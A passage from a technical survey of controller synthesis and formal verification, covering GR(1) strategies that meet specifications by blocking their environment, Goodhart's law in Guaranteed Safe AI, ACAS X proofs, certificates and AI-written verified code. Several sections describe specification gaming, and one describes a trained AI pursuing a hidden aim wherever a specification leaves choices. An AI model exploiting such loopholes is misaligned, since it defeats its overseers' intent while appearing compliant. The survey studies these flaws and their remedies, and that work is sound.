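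GR(1) synthesis, the method behind the ARM bus arbiter, rules out this trick. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, and here the system would break its guarantee first. But the rule doesn't help if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*, because the system then never breaks its guarantee at any definite moment and can again withhold grants forever. The rule also doesn't stop a flushing controller that keeps the level within limits until the valve has broken the assumption.

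Synthesis tools can produce strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the synthesis tool slugs a maze with two rows and three columns, where only the middle column connects the rows. A robot must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle can get in its way, so the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps returning to the other two corners. The robot and the obstacle are meant to take turns in the middle column. In the strategy slugs produced, the robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit either of its corners.

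GR(1) algorithms can produce a strategy in which the robot wins by blocking the environment, because the robot also wins if the environment forever fails at one of its own tasks. This holds whether the environment neglects the task or can't perform it because the robot is in the way.

An assumption can depend on the controller in ways that are easy to miss. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesised supervisors for machines whose actions can fail, such as a coffee maker with an unreliable grinder. No controller can guarantee coffee if the grinder fails every time, so one option is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. The simplest formula for this is too weak because it is true whenever the grinder is idle again and again. If the controller logs each failure before retrying, the grinder is idle between attempts, so the formula holds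 even if every attempt fails.

A natural fix is to add a memory bit that switches on at the first attempt and stays on until the grinder succeeds. The new assumption is that the bit can't stay on forever. But the controller decides whether to retry. If grinding fails once and the controller never tries again, the bit stays on, the assumption is false, and the controller no longer has to produce coffee. In tests on several tasks, this formulation could produce strategies that entered loops from which they couldn't reach the goal.

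In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly allowed a controller to force its environment to violate an assumption.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can test a specification for this weakness by replacing the controller's goals with an impossible one and running synthesis again. If a controller still exists, it must satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. The test takes about as much computation as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. It doesn't show whether a particular controller exploits the weakness, so Conner and colleagues also audit each finished controller for deadlocks and for loops that cut it off from its goal. Their software doesn't turn a controller into a runnable program if the audit confirms such a defect.

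Majumdar and colleagues changed the synthesis algorithm instead. They require a strategy to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after every finite history, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its recurring tasks. An engineer can't add this condition to the specification in temporal logic, because such a specification describes which sequences of events are acceptable, not what else the environment could still do.

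In the worst case, the number of steps grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis, in proportion to the number of assumptions, the number of guarantees and the square of the number of states. In the maze tests the new algorithm took about ten times as long, and its strategies were much larger:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
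| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |

Every strategy in the middle column blocks the obstacle. These strategies are small, presumably because the robot has nothing more to keep track of once it has parked. Preferring small controllers is usually harmless, but here it favours strategies that block the obstacle.

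Majumdar and colleagues point out a gap in the new condition. It guarantees that the obstacle has *some* way to do its tasks, but that way may not suit a real machine. For example, if the obstacle has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right, the robot might still be blocking the route the obstacle needs.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how well they cooperate with their environment. In one of their examples, an IT company promises that if a customer's computer breaks, it will either deliver a new one or get the old one working and add free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams on the way to the customer eventually clear. Several kinds of behaviour honour this contract:

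- The company blocks the road on purpose and does nothing else.
- It leaves the road alone and sends a technician with the supplies.
- It leaves the road alone and keeps delivering new computers, so its promise doesn't depend on the technician or the traffic.

Each of these ranks higher than the one before. The synthesis procedure returns a controller at the highest level that it can guarantee, and the controller moves up a level if the environment's behaviour later makes that possible. In the worst case this takes doubly exponential time, as does ordinary synthesis from LTL. The procedure rules out blocking only if a better controller exists, so if the company can keep its promise only by blocking the road, the procedure will return a controller that does so.

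In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert describe a similar remedy for GR(1). Their remedy produces controllers that don't prevent any assumption from holding, even when they could.

A controller can also become useless when an assumption fails by accident. The 2014 survey by Bloem and colleagues describes an air traffic system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether and still count as correct. The survey sets out four aims for a synthesised system: it should be correct, do its best when assumptions fail, keep trying when it can't guarantee success, and help the environment meet its assumptions. None of the methods it reviewed achieved all four.

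*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) addresses blocking and failed assumptions together. Its example is a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot shouldn't win by parking against a door to keep it shut, and it should still visit the other rooms if one door stays shut. The straightforward way to compute a single fixed strategy that meets both requirements takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees. The researchers instead compute a separate non-blocking strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, and the robot estimates from experience which set applies.

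This takes exponentially less computation, and in tests the method converged on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. However, its guarantee is weaker and covers only the long run. It also assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, and that none of those doors stays shut longer than some fixed limit.

### Specifications that a design can fully meet

Another response to loose specifications is to avoid rewarding extreme solutions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to guarantee the safety of AI systems relative to a model of the world. It allows only specifications that a system could in principle satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

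If a town sets a requirement, such as a water level between 1 and 9 litres, every controller that meets it gets the same score, and the search can stop at the first one. More computing power may find a controller sooner, but there is no gain in finding an extreme one. If the town instead sets an objective, such as a tower that holds as much water as possible, a taller tower always scores better, so a more powerful search will propose more extreme designs. A finished proof also removes a reason to keep searching, because it leaves no doubt within the model that the requirement is met. Without a proof, a planner might keep adding precautions in case it had not succeeded.

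Dalrymple and colleagues worry about Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, an engineer may replace "harm", which is hard to define, with something easier to measure. The substitute may track harm in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute.

The argument for bounded specifications is good but limited, because a bound removes the reward for going further without making the stopping point a good one. The flushing controller's specification is bounded, and the controller fully satisfied it within a minute with no pressure to do anything extreme, yet the town still ended up with an empty tower. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at optimising or planning.

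### What chooses among the permitted designs

Even a good specification usually permits many designs. As with the tank, the choice between them may depend on an accident of how the solver works or a preference for small circuits. The 2014 survey gives the example of a system that must answer two clients but never both at once, on the assumption that they never ask at the same time. If they ever do, the specification allows the system to ignore all later requests, and a tool that minimises circuit size may produce a system that does so.

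Engineers can make the choice deliberately by adding costs or rewards. In the same example, they could attach a cost to every grant that nobody asked for. This is much easier than listing every situation in which the system shouldn't give a grant. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) describes a general method, in which each step of the game has a reward *r* and controllers compete on their long-run average,

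(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n* as *n* grows.

The rewards can also be lists in order of priority, so that the second item matters only when the first is tied. The controller must still meet the ordinary specification, whatever the rewards are. According to *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017), deciding whether a controller can guarantee a given average reward under such a condition is in both NP and coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs.

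Suppose the tower's pump pushes water in from below, so it works harder the fuller the tower is. Pumping for a minute uses 10 + *x* units of energy, where *x* is the level at the start. The town keeps its limits of 1 and 9 litres and asks for the lowest average energy use under the worst pattern of draws. With draws of up to 2 litres a minute, every safe controller must pump at level 2. Users can bring the level down to 2 and hold it there, unless the controller keeps pumping at higher levels, which uses even more energy. So no controller can guarantee an average below 12 units a minute.

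The controller that pumps only when the level is 2 or less uses the least energy. Controller A can use 14 on average, and controller B can use 17. So the optimiser chooses a controller that keeps the tower nearly empty, and the tower may run dry within a minute or so if the pump fails. Low energy use may be a sensible way to compare a few ordinary controllers, but minimising it leads to one of the riskiest controllers that the specification allows. This is a small example of Goodhart's law. The limits on the level still help a great deal, because without them the option that uses the least energy would be never to pump.

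If the town replaces "as low as possible" with the bounded requirement "an average of at most 12", a controller can fully meet it. But in the long run, only controllers that behave like the one with the lowest average will meet it, so the town still gets a nearly empty tower. With a limit of 15, controller A would qualify too. A bounded specification allows less extreme controllers only if the bound is well short of the best achievable result.

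A trained model may also make the choice, as when GPT-5.5 proposed circuits for the contest problems. For the tank, the specification would leave the model five yes-or-no decisions, one for each level at which either pump setting is safe, and the model may make them according to preferences it acquired in training. A large design leaves far more such decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about how the AI that proposes an output was built, which has the advantage that people can check the output without understanding the AI. But the proof shows only that the output meets the specification, not why the AI chose it over the alternatives. If training has given the AI some other aim, it can pursue that aim wherever the specification leaves a choice.

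### Sabotage by a solver without goals

The search in slugs found the blocking strategy because blocking is one way to make the formula true, and the search covers every way that the model allows. The tool calculates sets of positions from the formula and finishes before any robot moves. It has no stake in what happens in the maze, although people usually expect such behaviour only from something with goals. They would assume that a person who parked in a corner to stop a colleague from working, and then claimed to be excused from their own work, was hostile or lazy.

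A solver can exploit only what is in its model. If an engineer leaves a tower's flushing valve out of the model, no synthesis tool will produce a controller that opens it. A more detailed model makes a guarantee more trustworthy, but it also gives the search more ways to meet a loose specification.

Slugs also has no reason to resist correction, whereas an agent that wanted the obstacle out of its way would have one. When Majumdar and colleagues ran their algorithm, an extension of slugs, on the same maze, the robot and the obstacle took turns.

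## Proofs about moving machines and learned controllers

The tank's level changed once a minute by whole litres, so a program could list the levels and try each one. A car's position and speed change continuously, while the software that brakes or accelerates acts only at certain moments. Computer scientists call this combination a hybrid system. Proofs about hybrid systems have to handle differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes.

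### A car that must stop before an obstacle

Let *s* be the distance from a car to an obstacle in metres, and *v* the car's speed in metres per second. Each second, the engine can add *c* to the speed, or the brakes can subtract *b*. The controller chooses between engine and brakes at least once every *T* seconds. The specification is that *s* stays above 0. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same model for a train that must stop before the end of the track it has permission to use.

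A braking car takes *v*/*b* seconds to stop. Its average speed until then is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*b* metres. It can stop in time only if

*s* > *v*²/2*b*.

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 5, the car needs more than 40 metres.

This condition is an invariant for braking. Let the margin be *s* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would be left after a full stop. While the car brakes, *s* falls at the rate *v*, and so does *v*²/2*b*, because *v* falls at the rate *b*. The margin therefore stays constant. A prover can establish this from the rates of change, without calculating where the car will be at any time.

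Accelerating uses up the margin, and the controller may not get another turn for T seconds. By then the car has travelled *v*T + *c*T²/2 metres and its speed is *v* + *c*T. It must still be able to stop, so the controller may accelerate only if

*s* > *v*T + *c*T²/2 + (*v* + *c*T)²/2*b*.

With *c* = 2 and T = 1, a car at 20 metres per second needs more than 69.4 metres.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can express the whole theorem in one formula. If G stands for the condition on accelerating, and *b*, *c* and T are positive, the theorem is

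*s* > *v*²/2*b* → [( ((?G; *a* := *c*) ∪ *a* := −*b*); *t* := 0; {*s*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *v* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ T} )\*] *s* > 0.

The part in square brackets is a small program that describes both the controller and the car:

- ?G lets the run continue only if G is true.
- *a* := *c* sets the acceleration to *c*.
- ∪ means that the program does either of two things.
- The curly brackets contain the differential equations. The car follows them for any length of time, as long as the conditions after "&" hold.
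- The star repeats everything before it any number of times.

For a program α, [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α. Since a run can end at any instant, the theorem covers every moment of the drive.

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. A person or program suggests proof steps, such as the invariant above, and the prover checks them. Much of the remaining work is arithmetic with real numbers, which KeYmaera X can pass to a tool such as the Wolfram Engine. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies these methods to the controller of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles.

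The theorem about the car holds for all positive values of *b*, *c* and T, but whoever installs the controller has to give it actual numbers. Suppose it uses *b* = 5 and the road is wet, so the brakes can provide only 3. With 45 metres to go at 20 metres per second, the controller's condition is still true. The car brakes the whole way and still hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second.

### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

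In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its redesign, ACAS X, can issue 16 vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report that no action is necessary.

The designers of ACAS X used optimisation to choose its advice. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. The model includes estimates of how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. An optimiser then calculated the expected value of each advisory in each situation, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The results are stored in a table of scores. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation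 and picks the advisory with the best score, after some corrections for factors such as closeness to the ground. This is planning over outcomes, although most of it happens before take-off. In the formula S(R(*x*)), *x* is the advisory, R is the model of encounters, and S adds up the penalties.

A good expected value does not rule out a near collision, which the developers define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it always prevents a near collision. They call these the advisory's safe region. They could not prove that the advice is always safe, because no advice helps two aircraft that are already too close to manoeuvre. They also could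 not verify the table directly, because one of its two parts alone has about 38 million points.

For example, suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching this rate. At a quarter of gravity, a pilot who responds at once reaches the rate in about 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The other aircraft must be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft are now more than about 4,900 feet apart. Climbing faster only increases the vertical separation. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before reacting needs another 4,000 feet, and the full model requires even more distance because it allows for a pilot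 who descends during the delay.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote the encounter as a dL program in which ACAS X may issue any advisory whose safe region contains the current situation, and the pilot may comply in any permitted way. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near collision can occur. They then compared the safe regions with the advice at the table's grid points and found that some of the table was provably safe. Elsewhere they found situations in which following the table could lead to a near collision, and they reported these counterexamples to the ACAS X developers.

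Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, because the theorem required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added regions in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This tested mild advisories such as "do not climb" more fairly and revealed unexpected behaviour that the simpler analysis had not.

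Both sets of proofs assume that the aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption about the intruder. It models the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre within limits, and proves that the pilot has a winning strategy from certain regions. The limits are unavoidable because nobody can guarantee an escape from an intruder more agile than their own aircraft.

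In this project, an optimiser chose the advice by comparing the predicted effects of the advisories, which gave no guarantee about any single encounter. A separate program, the prover, established a guarantee for whole regions without ranking the advisories inside them. The theorem doesn't refer to the score table, so the team could reuse the theorem when the developers released a new version. A person decided whether a counterexample should change the advice.

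### Synthesising the conditions for safe control

People worked out the safe regions for ACAS X and the two conditions for the car by hand. Kabra and colleagues built CESAR, a tool that finds such conditions automatically. An engineer supplies the differential equations, the possible actions and the safety requirement, and leaves the conditions blank.

CESAR treats filling in the blanks as a game, much as synthesis does for the tank. The controller picks actions, and its opponent chooses the delay, up to T seconds, before the controller's next turn. The best starting condition covers every state from which a perfect controller could stay safe forever. A moving train can't use this definition directly, because it would have to solve the game. CESAR instead looks for an ordinary formula, starting with a much weaker controller that picks one action and never changes it. For the train that action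 is braking, and the result is *s* > *v*²/2*b*. CESAR then allows acceleration whenever this condition is certain to hold at the next turn, which gives G.

A controller sometimes has to switch actions to stay safe. In another example, a robot can move only left or down, at a fixed speed. It is moving left along a corridor that turns downwards, with a dead end to the left just past the turn. Before the corner, neither action is safe forever, so the robot has to go left and then switch to down. CESAR finds this plan by allowing the controller one switch. It also finds that the plan works only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width between the controller's decisions, because otherwise it may pass the opening before it can act. In both examples, CESAR can also prove that no larger set of starting states would be safe.

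The result is a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in many states and leaves the choice to another controller. That controller can be an unverified neural network, with a run-time monitor that checks its actions against the envelope. Unlike a tool that minimises circuit size, CESAR doesn't have to choose one safe design over another, because it aims for the most permissive envelope. It must also ensure that at least one action is always available, because an envelope that forbids every action would be vacuously safe.

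CESAR relies on algebra whose running time can grow doubly exponentially, which limits the problems it can handle. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) extended the approach to systems in which an opponent also makes choices. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) added a language model, GPT-5, which suggests proof steps and conditions for KeYmaera X and other tools to check. They tested the combined system on five problems that existing automatic tools could not solve. It proved all five theorems when people supplied the conditions, and it synthesised the conditions itself for four.

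One of the theorems is about cooling a nuclear plant, and a human expert took three days to prove it. Four parallel runs with GPT-5 found a proof in 47 minutes and cost about seven dollars in model calls. Each problem has only a few changing quantities, but the theorems hold for any values of the constants and for an unlimited time.

Another problem concerns a forest department that must keep prey and predators above minimum numbers. It can add animals but not remove them, and it never knows when it will next get the chance. Suppose the numbers of prey *x* and predators *y* follow

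*x*′ = 2*x* − 0.1*xy* and *y*′ = 0.01*xy* − *y*.

With 100 prey and 20 predators, both rates are zero, so the populations stay constant however long the department waits. If there are now 70 prey and 15 predators, the department can add 30 prey and 5 predators. The theorem is that the department has a winning strategy, and proving it requires saying how many animals to add. GPT-5's 49-line proof contains the general formula for these numbers. Kabra and colleagues count this task as verification, but the proof includes a plan, as Green's proofs did in the 1960s.

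### Certificates

The car's margin is an example of a certificate, an object that proves a guarantee and is hard to find but easy to check. Engineers use several kinds of certificate for moving systems. One kind, the Lyapunov function, proves that a system settles at a target state. It assigns each state a number V, similar to energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves.

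Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, use this small system as an example:

*x*′ = −*x* + *xy* and *y*′ = −*y*.

One can think of *x* and *y* as the amounts by which two readings differ from their targets. Try V = *x*² + *ky*², where *k* is a positive number still to be chosen. Its rate of change is 2*x* · *x*′ + 2*ky* · *y*′, so the defining inequality is

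−2*x*² + 2*x*²*y* − 2*ky*² < 0

at every point except the target. Abate and colleagues want a certificate for the circle of radius 100 around the target. Trying a few values of *k* by hand gives:

| *k* | A point where V rises | Rate of change of V there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* = 3, *y* = 2 | +10 |
| 10 | *x* = 10, *y* = 2 | +120 |
| 2,500 | none in the circle | |

The value 2,500 works. Dividing the inequality by 2 gives *x*²(*y* − 1) < 2,500*y*². If *y* is at most 1, the left side is zero or negative, and the two sides are equal only at the target. If *y* is greater than 1, the left side is at most 10,000(*y* − 1), because *x*² is at most 10,000. This never exceeds 2,500*y*², because the difference is 2,500(*y* − 2)², which is never negative. The two sides could be equal only if *x* were 100 or −100 and *y* were 2, and those points are just outside the circle. So V falls everywhere in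 the circle except at the target. A system that starts where V is below 10,000, an ellipse inside the circle, stays in that ellipse and must approach the target.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. The function is at least zero wherever the system may start and negative wherever the system is unsafe. Where the function equals zero, it must be rising as the system moves, so the system can't cross into the negative region. This is the continuous version of the tank's invariant.

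If chance affects a system, it may be impossible to guarantee that it won't fail, but a supermartingale can bound the probability of failure. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses one that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least λ in the unsafe region. Its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount every step until the system reaches its target or the unsafe region. With λ = 20, the system has at most a 5% chance of entering the unsafe region, just as a gambler who starts with 1 coin in an unfavourable game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. The probability that the system never reaches either region is zero, because the expected value can't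 keep falling by a fixed amount without becoming negative.

Žikelić and colleagues train a neural controller and a certificate for each of several short tasks, and chain the tasks to complete a longer one. If each of two tasks succeeds at least 95% of the time, the chain succeeds at least about 90% of the time. The guarantee gets weaker with every added task, so they also prove a tighter bound for each task.

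All these certificates replace a question about the system's whole future with a condition on what happens next from each state. The inequality for V contains no times or trajectories, but it determines where the system will end up. A search for a controller with such a certificate can therefore select one for its long-run effects without simulating them.

### Training against a checker

The table of values for *k* shows in miniature how programs find certificates. Abate and colleagues automated the process with a small neural network that computes V:

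- A learner trains the network to satisfy the conditions at a set of sample points.
- A checker searches the whole region for a point where a condition fails.
- If the checker finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples, along with some points nearby, and resumes training.
- If the checker proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

In the paper's example, the loop succeeded in the third round after two counterexamples, but it could in principle go on forever. The extra points are there because a network trained on one new point at a time may correct its error at that point and still fail right beside it.

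The same loop can train a neural controller together with its certificate. The controller can then change when the checker finds a counterexample, so the search is a form of synthesis. A counterexample may mean that the controller is bad or only that the certificate is, and changing either one can fix the failure.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) apply a similar method to computer hardware, using a trained network as a certificate that a circuit meets a specification in temporal logic. They tested the method on 194 problems. For any time limit under five hours, it solved on average 11% more of them than the leading commercial tool.

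Checking gets harder as networks grow, and the general-purpose solvers many researchers have used tend to become very slow on larger systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker designed for neural networks. To prove that an expression is positive throughout a range of states, the checker calculates a simple lower bound for the expression. If the bound is positive, the expression is proved positive on that range. Otherwise, the checker splits the range into smaller ones and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these ranges at once.

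With small changes, the same software can plan a machine's actions. Li and colleagues show how to give it a model of the machine and a cost for each step, and have it search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost. It calculates bounds the same way it does when checking for a state that breaks a rule. In both planning and checking, the model of the machine may be a neural network trained on data.

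### Results and sizes in 2026

The size of a moving system is usually given as its number of state variables. The car has two, distance and speed, while a standard model of a quadcopter's flight has 12. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 233 examples from the research literature and merged near-duplicates, leaving 80 distinct systems. Only seven had five or more variables. They think this reflects what solvers can handle rather than what engineers need, so they added 25 harder systems, raising the number with five or more variables from seven to 25.

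Their program has a language model propose a formula for the certificate and, if needed, a controller. Ordinary solvers check the conditions they can, and an AI agent tries to prove the rest in Lean. The agent can write only the proof, not the statement being proved. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which gets up to five attempts per system.

In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the barrier function

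1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂²,

whose boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Solvers quickly verified three of the four conditions, including that the controller stays within its permitted range. The last condition, that the function rises everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The Lean agent proved it on the third attempt. On the circle, the controller contributes at least 1 to the rate of change, and the machine's own motion can subtract at most 0.7, so the function always rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

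The program verified 81 of the 105 systems: 66 of the 80 from the literature and 15 of the 25 harder ones. With a single attempt and no feedback, it would have verified 63. Five earlier tools, most of which train neural networks, could attempt 51 of the systems between them. They verified 19 under their own rules, which in some cases exclude a small area around the target or allow approximate answers. Only 11 of those 19 certificates met the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues' program verified 40 of the same 51 systems, but missed two that the earlier tools had verified under their own rules.

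## AI systems that write programs together with proofs

The AI agent that Cao and colleagues used for certificates could write a proof in Lean but could not change the statement it was proving. In "vericoding", a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification it is given. In some systems the model writes the specification too.

### How a model writes proved code

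Suppose the task is a function that returns the largest number in a list. The specification assumes that the list isn't empty, and it requires two things:

- The result is one of the numbers in the list.
- No number in the list is larger than the result.

The model might propose a loop that reads the list from left to right and keeps the largest number so far, *m*, starting from *m* = 0. The checker needs an invariant to prove anything about a loop, so the model also proposes the invariant that after the loop has read *i* numbers, *m* is one of them and none is larger.

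The checker returns an error, because before the loop has read anything, *m* can't be one of the numbers it has read. The bug is real, since the program would return 0 for the list −3, −5. The model uses the error message to revise the program so that *m* starts as the first number and *i* starts at 1. Now the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and at the end of the list it is the same as the specification, so the checker accepts the program.

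Larger programs also need lemmas, smaller theorems that the main proof uses, and the cycle of proposals and errors can go on for days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a verification researcher's account, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one step of a compiler was correct. Claude wrote 7,800 lines of proof in about four days, sometimes working unattended for many hours. A similar proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the new proof, but chose which theorem to attempt next and explained the reasoning when Claude got stuck.

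Models mostly write programs with proofs in three languages. Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier uses an automatic solver to prove the necessary conditions. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a popular language for operating systems and other low-level software. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. With a solver, the model has much less to write, but the solver may fail without indicating why, whereas Lean shows what remains to be proved. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that this feedback makes Lean better suited to AI.

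### Benchmark results

The 2025 results didn't support de Moura's preference. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models finished specifications in all three languages, and the models did best in Dafny and worst in Lean. The paper suggests that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than from programs, and its test setup showed them the state of a Lean proof only five times per task. The tasks also differed between languages. *AlgoVeri* removes that difference by using the same specifications in each language for 77 classical algorithms.

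*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores code, specifications and proofs separately. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that a model can do well on each part and still fail at the whole task, because an error in its own specification changes what it then has to program and prove. A more recent benchmark, VeriContest, therefore has an end-to-end score. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 687 VeriContest problems.

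| Benchmark | Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | several | code and proof in Dafny | 82.2% |
| | | code and proof in Verus | 44.2% |
| | | code and proof in Lean | 26.8% |
| *AlgoVeri* | Gemini-3 Flash | code and proof in Dafny | 40.3% |
| *VERINA* | OpenAI o3 | code | 72.6% |
| | | specification | 52.3% |
| | | proof, one attempt | 4.9% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | end to end | 5.5% |
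| | Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | end to end | 1.9% |

Vempaty and colleagues' own system uses seven agents with different jobs, all running on Opus 4.7, and scored 7.8% on the VeriContest problems. They caution that the system had more chances to repair its mistakes than the single attempt allowed for the results in the table.

The easier benchmarks no longer require a large model. A programmer added 26 tasks in SPARK, a language for safety-critical software, to the vericoding benchmark. According to *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, an open model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of them on a desktop computer. Other benchmarks now use larger programs. *Vero* (2026) consists of 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and a change in one file can break a proof in another.

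The most realistic test so far is *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which uses 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Proving a whole project correct would be far too much work, so Ma and colleagues model only the code that a repair changes and use axioms to describe everything that code calls. For example, under one axiom, a plotting function in a certain mode returns all the points it receives in the same order. The team checked the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. The proofs apply to a translation of the repair, not to the Python code that the project runs. The team compared the two on at least 100,000 inputs per repair, but nobody has proved that they always agree.

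Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the bugs without a formal specification, as judged by hidden tests, though about a quarter of the patches that passed were still wrong on some other input. When given a correct formal specification, it fixed 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. The supplied specifications came from a process that had access to the correct repair and the hidden tests, so some of the gain may come from information missing from the bug report, although Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for leaks of the repair itself.

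### An operating system and an encryption library

The largest projects of 2026 are far larger than these benchmarks, mostly because people planned them and agents had weeks or months to work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembler, somewhat fewer than seL4's. The proof took 102 days and has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq).

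The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and after a power cut at any moment. To prove it, the agents had to cover everything underneath, including memory protection, the disk and the file system. They worked from the compiled kernel, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

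The theorem restricts what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a system that never prints anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running xv6 and watching it print. The theorem also doesn't restrict the output once a user has overwritten the shell, the program that reads commands, although the kernel must stay intact. The theorem depends on a model of the hardware, which they tested against an emulator, a simulated chip and a real circuit board.

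The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. In one, the counter of links to a file could overflow and become negative, after which deleting a link crashed the system. The official model of the processor also had a bug, which let one core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed. Whenever the team changed xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, far less time than it had taken to re-verify seL4 after a single new feature.

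In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Another 5.3 million lines show that the compiled library implements it. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The proof failed, as it should, on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It covers parts of the protocol but not the rest of the app.

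People wrote xv6 and Signal, so apart from bug fixes these projects are verification of a finished design. In other projects AI wrote the programs as well:

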